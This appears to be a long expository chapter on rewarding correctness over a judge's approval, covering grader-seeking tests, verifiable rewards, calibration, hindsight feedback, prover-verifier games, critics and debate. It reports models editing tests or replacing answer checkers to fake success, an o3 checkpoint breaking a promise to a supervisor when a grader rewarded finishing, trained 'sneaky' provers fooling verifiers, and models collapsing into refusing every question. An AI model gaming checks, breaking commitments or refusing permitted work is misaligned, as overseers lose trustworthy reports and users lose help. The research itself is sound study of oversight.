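Some errors break rules that a program can check, so no judge is needed to find them. In *A Method for Evaluating Deep Generative Models of Images*, Deshpande, Anastasio and Brooks (2021) designed sets of training images, called stochastic context models, that allow this kind of check. The images in a set vary at random but all satisfy the same rules. In one set, each image is a grid of 64 letters. The arrangement varies, but every grid has exactly 24 Hs, 16 Ls, 8 Xs and so on, and every X has a Y to its right. Chest X-rays follow similar rules about the number of ribs and where they sit relative to the lungs.

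The researchers trained two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN2, on these grids. They kept 10,000 images from each GAN in which every letter was recognisable. About 99% of these passed a standard statistical test of the mix of letters, but only 18 of ProGAN's images and 6 of StyleGAN2's contained exactly the right number of each letter. The GANs had learned how common each letter is on average, but not that the count is fixed in every image. A generator with the same fault could draw chests that almost all have the wrong number of ribs, even though the average is right.

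The diffusion model in the 2023 study did far better, with the right letters in 9,852 of 10,000 images. On another set, made up of patterns of bright and dark tiles, it got the patterns right in 99% of images, but the brightness of the pixels in the tiles never passed a test against the prescribed distribution. That failure may be less serious than it sounds, since each image has more than 20,000 bright pixels and a statistical test on that many can reject very small deviations. The rare wrong letter grids are more worrying because they looked as good as the correct ones, so someone checking a few images would probably have approved the whole collection.

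An output that breaks a rule is wrong, no matter who approved it. Passing shows only that the output follows that rule, and Deshpande, Anastasio and Brooks describe their tests as "necessary but not sufficient". The tests show what a type of generator can learn from grids of letters, so they can't establish whether a particular X-ray is correct.

Where nobody can write down the rules, a developer can test the outputs on a downstream task. *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) did this with synthetic brain scans, which were given to a program that outlines structures such as tumours. The program's results often ranked the generators differently from the usual measures of image quality. Almost none of those measures changed when the researchers distorted a tumour's boundary, and some, including FID, gave good scores to a generator that had only memorised its training images.

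But Deo and colleagues warn that downstream tasks often fail to reveal when generated images lack variety or look poor. For example, a program can outline the tumour perfectly in a thousand images that all show the same one. Small differences in downstream scores may also be noise, as they may have been when Prakash and colleagues tuned a generator to radiologists' preferences.

### Setting the grader against the user

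A language model that does what its user wants behaves exactly like one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the user wants what the grader rewards. The last test makes the two goals differ. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the information that models have about their graders.

They couldn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should follow the user because graders would reward that. Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. These said, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one way of writing a list in code, while users prefer another that works equally well. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The researchers'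 shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = (how often a copy uses style A after learning that the grader rewards A and users prefer B) − (how often it uses A after learning the reverse).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows the user. The documents have to describe both parties, because when early versions described only one, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, and the researchers couldn't tell whose preference the models were following.

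The most striking results come from a test of honesty that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish a programming task. Højmark and colleagues compared o3, an older OpenAI model, at two stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

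| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the documents about honesty, the later model broke its promise only 9% of the time, so it looks more trustworthy than the earlier one. The other column shows how much this depended on what the model had learned about the grader. In tests of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour also grew over the run. Conflicts between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed the model's behaviour much less.

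To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly ahead for the model trained to please users. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap was 86 points for one of these models, up from 33 without that training, but for the other it rose only from 2 to 15.

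A gap near zero is hard to interpret. The grader may have no influence on the model's behaviour, or the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task, as often happened in some settings. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they doubt it will keep working on models that can recognise implanted information. Training on the documents may also change the model in other ways.

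The gap also doesn't measure correctness. A model that follows its grader will be right wherever the grader is right. A model can also produce undetected errors without any information about a grader, as with the programs that passed only the easy tests. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model's outputs are correct, and they still have to be compared with the right answers.

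## Rewards computed from the truth

A developer who has the right answers can also use them to compute the reward. A verifiable reward comes from comparing the output with a known answer, running it against tests or passing it through a proof checker, so nobody's impression of the output affects the reward. Real checkers are imperfect, but a perfect one would have s = 1 and f = 0 in the approval formula. Expected reward would then equal p, and the system could raise it only by being right more often.

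### Checking answers and programs

In the usual training loop, the model writes several answers to a question, say eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. If two of the eight are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

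Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and in a separate run on mathematics problems it rose from 56.1% to 72.9%. These are gains in correctness itself, but they didn't carry over to other tasks. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% before training.

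An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. If it requires an exact match, it will reject "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", which lowers s. A looser match accepts more right answers but also some wrong ones. For programs, the check is usually a set of tests, and a program can pass them without solving the task, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) collected cruder cases. One model that had to sort documents into groups could write the expected groups into its code, and another could replace the function that checked its answers with one that always reports success.

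A weak set of tests is therefore another judge for the system to satisfy. Rad and colleagues advise developers to measure s − f before they spend heavily on training. They also found that, for the same s − f, false approvals often do more damage than false rejections. But *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on a simple task with checkers that made the same kinds of mistake every time. Depending on the pattern of mistakes, training slowed, stalled or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor s − f reliably predicted which. The researchers wrote the error patterns by hand, so it isn't clear how often real checkers cause such collapses.

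### A proof of 17 million lines

Proof checkers come closest to f = 0. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, a program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. No mathematician could read that much code in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

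Dozens of people compiled the library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through the full proof in about 28 minutes. A flaw in Lean's own logic could in principle let a false proof through, but two of the checkers come with a formal proof that, given standard set theory, they can't accept a false one.

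All this shows that the library proves a formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. That was easy here because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is stated as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the statement, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement also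 required a to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system recently proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them. A Lean file may also prove less than readers assume when they see "checked in Lean". In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

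When AI writes the proof, the statement may be the only part that a person contributes. Claude agents produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to Anthropic, its staff wrote only the one-line Lean statement of the goal. Proof checkers also have a low recognition rate for ordinary mathematics, because a correct proof in prose earns no reward until somebody translates it into formal code.

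### Paying for honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for knowledge. Damani and colleagues therefore had the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. The model then receives 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p, and −q² otherwise. On average it receives

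p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when the model states its true probability of being right, so stating that probability maximizes its average reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. When the model states its true probability p, its average reward is p², so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

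Without the correctness term, the reward would be −(q − c)². An answer honestly stated at 60% confidence would then earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Some other ways of scoring confidence favor the deliberately wrong answer even with the correctness term. With the logarithmic score, which statisticians often use, an even guess stated at 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still less than 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works for any suitable score with a limited range.

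The table shows their results for the model trained on HotpotQA. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other collections | Calibration error, six other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
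| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar questions, rewarding correctness alone made the model's confidence less reliable than before training. The calibration reward roughly halved the error on these questions, to 0.21, which is still large. Telling the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the reward. A separate network trained to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, but it requires running a second large model.

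### Penalties for wrong answers

A reward can also discourage guessing by letting the model say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give no credit for this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine award nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits it doesn't know. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects

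p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Some school examinations have used such penalties for years.

Developers have begun to train on scores of this kind. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The model almost stopped saying "I don't know" under a plain right-or-wrong reward, but kept saying it under the penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with a small reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it declined to answer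 41% of the questions. Wrong answers fell by 22 points, so up to 19 points of the refusals replaced right answers. Another model given the same reward refused to answer anything. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model so rarely said "I don't know" at the start that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can end up refusing everything. If the training questions are so hard that a model answering all of them would lose points on average, training lowers its general tendency to answer, even on easy questions. Once the model answers only one question in 10,000, there is hardly ever a right answer to reward. The penalty developers usually add for drifting away from the original model then does little to restore the tendency to answer, because the effects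 of the reward and the penalty on that tendency are both proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers, and so both vanish as a approaches zero.

In Che and colleagues' experiments with a small model, its median probability of answering, across 500 questions it knew well, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A developer could easily miss the collapse because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. A larger model collapsed as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues deliberately chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, so other training sets may not cause a collapse. But Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), who developed a different way of rewarding abstention called *KARL*,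 also found that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can leave a model stuck refusing to answer early in training.

The standard training loop can also distort the penalty. If a model gives one answer and seven refusals to a question, dividing by the standard deviation turns the answer's reward into +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 3 then works like a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure rather than the 75% the developer wanted.

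Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, then applying the confidence threshold only when people use it. They also give correctness more weight than calibration. With equal weights, a model that reports its true chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p². This curve is almost flat near zero, so slight improvement on questions the model almost always gets wrong barely raises its reward. With this method, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

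### Rating advice after its consequences

When a developer has no answer key, the consequences of following the advice may eventually show whether it was right. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, applied this idea to the shopping assistant whose false claims pleased customers. Standard RLHF asks customers for a rating right after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the customer decides whether to buy, learns whether the product has the required feature, and only then rates the assistant. The assistant can still make a sale with a false promise, but it can't change what the customer later learns about the product.

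Training this way with real customers would be slow and would expose them to bad purchases, so the researchers had a larger language model play the customer, simulate the outcome and give the rating. They then tested the trained assistants on 200 real people, who rated them from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome. In the table, true utility is −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

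| Feedback during training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Share who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, but people who used the one trained on immediate feedback would on average have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight feedback also helped outside shopping, raising the model's average score on a set of tests for hallucination in text from 0.44 to 0.50. After training with immediate feedback, the score was 0.43.

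The shop is an easy case because a customer can tell at once whether a television has 8K resolution. A patient may never learn whether a different treatment would have worked better, and some consequences take years to appear. A developer can simulate those consequences, but the reward is then only as accurate as the simulation. It is also harder to judge advice from outcomes when people don't follow it. Participants in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't later give an assistant a lower rating for talking them out of a good purchase.

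### Comparing images with the truth

A program that reconstructs or translates scans can also learn from the truth about the patient. Its training can minimise a sum of up to three errors:

difference from the true image + a × disagreement with the scanner's data + b × error on a medical task,

where a and b set the weight of each term.

Rewarding a program for closeness to the true image requires paired data, such as a complete scan of the same patient. Comparing each output with its own original rewards the program for preserving that patient's anatomy, and in Cohen, Luck and Honari's experiments the translator trained only on such differences showed the least bias. But an average over pixels, like SSIM, gives small structures very little weight. In an image 256 pixels wide and high, a lesion 8 pixels across covers about 0.1% of the area, so erasing it may reduce the reward less than a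 slight error in brightness everywhere else. Minimising squared error also favours blurred images when the measurements leave the true image uncertain, though a developer may accept this given the drawbacks of perfect realism.

Measuring how far an image disagrees with the scanner's data doesn't require a complete scan, so a program can do it for every patient, even after training. But penalizing that disagreement has no effect on invented structures that fit the data, such as those Kim and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations.

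A task error can weight the lesion by its importance. For example, a second program outlines tumours in the reconstructed scan, and training penalises any difference from the outline a specialist drew on the complete scan. But if the second program stays fixed, the reconstruction program may learn to add faint patterns that lead the second program to the right outline but mean nothing to a radiologist. The developer can test for this with an outlining program that was not used in training. A task error also does not protect structures that nobody has labelled.

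### Rubrics where no cheap check exists

Most expert work has no answer key or quick test, so developers often have a language model score the output against a rubric, a written list of criteria like the dermatologists' checklists for skin photographs. A rubric makes the judging more specific, but the score still measures the model's approval, because the model must judge whether the output meets each criterion.

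Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied AI agents that handle tasks such as customer service. An agent may identify the customer, explain its plan and politely confirm a booking that never went through. A judge that reads only the conversation record tends to approve such failures. The researchers started with runs whose true outcomes they knew from the customer-service database. A language model judged these runs using a rubric, and a program repeatedly rewrote the rubric in response to the model's mistakes, keeping the version that best matched the true outcomes.

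On new runs, the judge approved 11.5% of the failures with the resulting rubric and 17.3% with a general one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The difference comes from just three runs and could easily be due to chance. The judge also evaluated only finished runs, and an agent trained on its verdicts might learn to write records that fool it more often. Still, the method shows how a developer can use a limited number of known outcomes to improve a judge for cases where the outcome is unknown.

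### Which reward errors slow training

Rubrics and test suites often give partial credit, for instance for meeting three criteria out of five. That seems fairer than all or nothing, but it can trap a model at half-right answers. Shang and colleagues explain why with a simplified model of training. In its simplest version, the score that determines how often the system produces an output changes at the rate

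probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer 49% of the time, a half-right answer 50% of the time and a right answer 1% of the time. The table shows how strongly training initially raises or lowers the probability of each.

| Answer | Reward with partial credit | Push | Reward without partial credit | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −0.127 | 0 | −0.005 |
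| Half right | 0.5 | +0.120 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Right | 1 | +0.007 | 1 | +0.010 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the half-right answer sixteen times as strongly as the right one, because the system already gives it so often. Without partial credit, only the right answer becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that training with partial credit can stay stuck near half-right answers for an arbitrarily long time. They also found in experiments that partial credit can hurt when the system produces partly correct outputs much more often than fully correct ones.

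The same formula shows that an undeserved reward usually does no harm if it is still below the average, because training continues to push that output down. An undeserved reward above the average can do harm even if right answers earn more, since the system may keep producing the wrong output for a long time before it shifts to the right ones. Counting how often a reward model ranks two answers wrongly ignores these differences. Shang and colleagues devised measures that give more weight to the harmful mistakes. These were usually better at predicting how well a language model would perform after RLHF, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Their proofs cover only a single question.

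### Right answers with wrong reasons

A reward for the final answer doesn't penalise a bad explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, points out that a right answer reached by flawed steps counts as a false approval if the developer wanted sound reasoning. On a question with two options, an invented argument will lead to the right option about half the time by luck, so if the argument is what matters, f is about 0.5 even with a perfect answer key. With four options, f is about 0.25. It is much lower when the answer is a six-digit number, but a solution can reach the right number and still contain a step that doesn't follow.

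People often use the explanation to decide whether to trust an answer, so this gap matters most when a model trained on questions with known answers is used on questions without them. A proof in Lean avoids the problem because the kernel checks every step. For reasoning in ordinary language, some developers use process reward models, which score each step, but these are language models too and can give a plausible mistake a high score. Prover–verifier training instead rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check.

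## Making errors easier for the judge to catch

Where developers can't compute a reward from the truth, they still have to reward a judge's approval, but they can make the judge harder to fool. In the first example of the approval formula, errors made up 18% of what the judge approved. If help lowered that judge's false approval rate from 30% to 10%, that share would fall to 7%, and each extra point of correctness would add 0.8 points of approval instead of 0.6. To help the judge, developers can train the model to write solutions that are easy to check, or have a second model criticise the solutions or argue against them.

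### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on less optimised ones. They had the most trouble with problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where they most needed to find errors. Training on correctness doesn't always have this effect. Wen and colleagues' models trained on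 true correctness misled their judges less often, though those judges had at least three minutes rather than 45 seconds.

To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power in initial training. Each round has two stages, which use separate sets of problems with known answers:

1. The verifier compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
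2. The prover writes a batch of solutions under instructions to be either helpful or "sneaky". Training rewards the helpful prover for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that do.

The verifier's training data then includes the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round. The table shows the rewards in the version that worked best.

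| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scoring 2 points above the batch average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, scoring 2 points above the batch average | −2 | +2 |
| Right or wrong, scoring average or below | −1 | −1 |

A right solution that the verifier finds unconvincing loses a point, so the helpful prover has to be both right and easy to follow.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. Two rounds later, its arithmetic was correct, but it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3 and made her father 75 instead of 45.

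Contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. Unlike the verifier, the contractors had not trained on each new trick, and they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call that part of the study potentially flawed.

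The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a prover rewarded for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. They propose using two models instead: a solver that is trained for correctness alone and then stays fixed, and a translator that rewrites the solver's solutions so a small verifier can check them, keeping the same final answer. Training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing.

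In Kim and Lee's experiment with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%, though part of the gap may be because that model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

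All these games require known answers during training. A model trained this way would be useful on tasks without known answers only if it kept writing checkable solutions to unfamiliar kinds of problems. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it would.

### Critics that point out flaws

A developer can also leave the output as it is and give the judge a list of its possible faults. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir", but it checked only whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name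 would also pass, but it exaggerated other issues in the program.

Someone has to judge the critiques too, so training a critic on raters' approval could reward convincing complaints about faults that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and then rate critiques of the altered code. The contractors therefore knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention. For code without planted bugs, raters often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such ratings did much worse in automated tests.

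CriticGPT, the trained critic, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that made more points caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and caught a similar number of real ones.

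McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The original contractors had therefore missed errors that a critic could help people find.

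However, the contractors did not confirm a serious problem in about three quarters of the cases, so those complaints were minor, invented, or real but unrecognised. The comparison with 6% is also imperfect, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out. Some contractors may also have accepted complaints that were convincing but wrong.

A critic that invents faults lowers both the judge's recognition rate, s, and the false approval rate, f. Suppose s falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and f from 0.3 to 0.15. For a system that is right 60% of the time, errors fall from 18% to 12% of approved outputs. But s − f is still 0.6, so improving correctness earns no more approval than before. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training data, and they did not train a model on ratings made with the critic's help.

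### Two models on opposite sides

In a debate, unlike a one-way critique, both sides can respond to each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than telling the truth when an opponent is looking for errors.

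*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Two copies of a language model could read the story and argued for opposite answers, one of them correct. The judge saw their arguments but not the story. The debate lasted three rounds, with each argument limited to 150 words, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

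For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked questions. The adviser had 300 words per argument, so the judge got the same amount of text in both formats. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. The figure for people who had read the story comes from an earlier study.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge has the story |
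|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In both formats, half of the arguments were for the right answer, so s − f can be calculated from the judge's accuracy, as it was for Wen and colleagues' readers. For human judges, s − f was 0.56 with a single adviser and 0.76 with a debate. For the language model, it rose from 0.08 to about 0.5.

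Khan and colleagues also made the advisers and debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. A language-model judge became less accurate as single advisers grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater arguing for the right answer benefited more.

The verified quotations may be essential to this result. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. Most models are also trained to be honest, which may make them worse at arguing for a wrong answer. When people chose wrongly, the debater with the right answer had usually argued weakly or picked poor quotations.

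*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments. In some tasks, the judge lacked the article that the debaters were discussing. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the task and the judge.

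| Judge | Judge lacks the article | Judge has the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped most, every judge did better with the article itself. Debate clearly gives judges information they lack, but there is much less evidence that it makes up for a lack of skill. A specialist who can see the whole program but can't find the bug is in the same position as the judges in the right-hand column.

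In another comparison, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a model in ordinary use would. Judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so s and f were nearly equal. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the adviser's wrong choices but also more of its right ones.

On questions about an article, judges were nevertheless more accurate overall with the single adviser. The adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. A judge can therefore be highly accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and a training reward depends on that distinction.

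Both experiments used models far weaker than current ones. Neither trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, so the results show how debate works before a system has learned to exploit its judge.

### Errors that the better judge still misses

Helping the judge increases the reward for correctness relative to errors the judge can now catch. It doesn't reduce the reward for errors the judge still misses. In this example, a critic helps a judge catch ordinary errors but not hidden ones.

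| Output | Approved by the judge alone | Approved with the critic's help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary error | 50% | 10% |
| Hidden error | 95% | 95% |

Without the critic, replacing an ordinary error with a correct output gains 40 points of approval, and replacing it with a hidden error gains 45. With the critic, the gains are 80 and 85, so the hidden error still gains five points more than the correct output.

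A better judge can still help if the errors it misses become hard enough for the prover to find. Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence for this by training new provers to fool the verifiers from each round of the game. These provers generally needed more training steps to fool later verifiers. After the first rounds, none of them learned to fool a verifier about a hundredth their size within 8,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few kinds of attack, and a stronger model or longer training might still succeed.

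They also rewarded a prover for the verifier's score, regardless of correctness. They trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, added its solutions to the verifier's training data, and repeated the process. Accuracy usually took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some verifiers it no longer did so within 8,000 steps. However, the contractors were not significantly better at judging the solutions from later rounds. This was another potentially flawed pilot study, but it suggests that making a verifier harder to fool doesn't necessarily make solutions easier for people to check.

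Critics may not be good enough to help on harder problems, where hiding errors is rewarded most. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of programs for difficult programming contests, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct program, and the critic couldn't find the bugs in the wrong ones.

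AI judges also miss some errors that people would catch. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense text that a top-ranked reward model almost always scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Developers can catch this kind of error by reading some of the highest-scoring outputs.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a debate, the opponent is supposed to find the hidden errors. But when Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems, the opponent sometimes knew that an argument was wrong and couldn't find the mistake (*Debate update*, 2020). They call an argument like this obfuscated. It has many steps and only a few flaws, and neither debater knows where the flaws are.

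Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But to say which one, she would have to learn something about where the factors lie. If the debate continued in the same way, she would have to find them. All she can do is insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

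Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking her proof. They found no such difference to point to in the physics problems. There, a dishonest debater could support the answer he had to defend with a claim that would be true about half the time even if the answer was wrong, then support that claim in the same way. After enough steps, he was either defending something true or had made many false claims that nobody had challenged. The judge couldn't reject an argument just for being complicated, because honest arguments were also long and a mistake in one step could ruin them.

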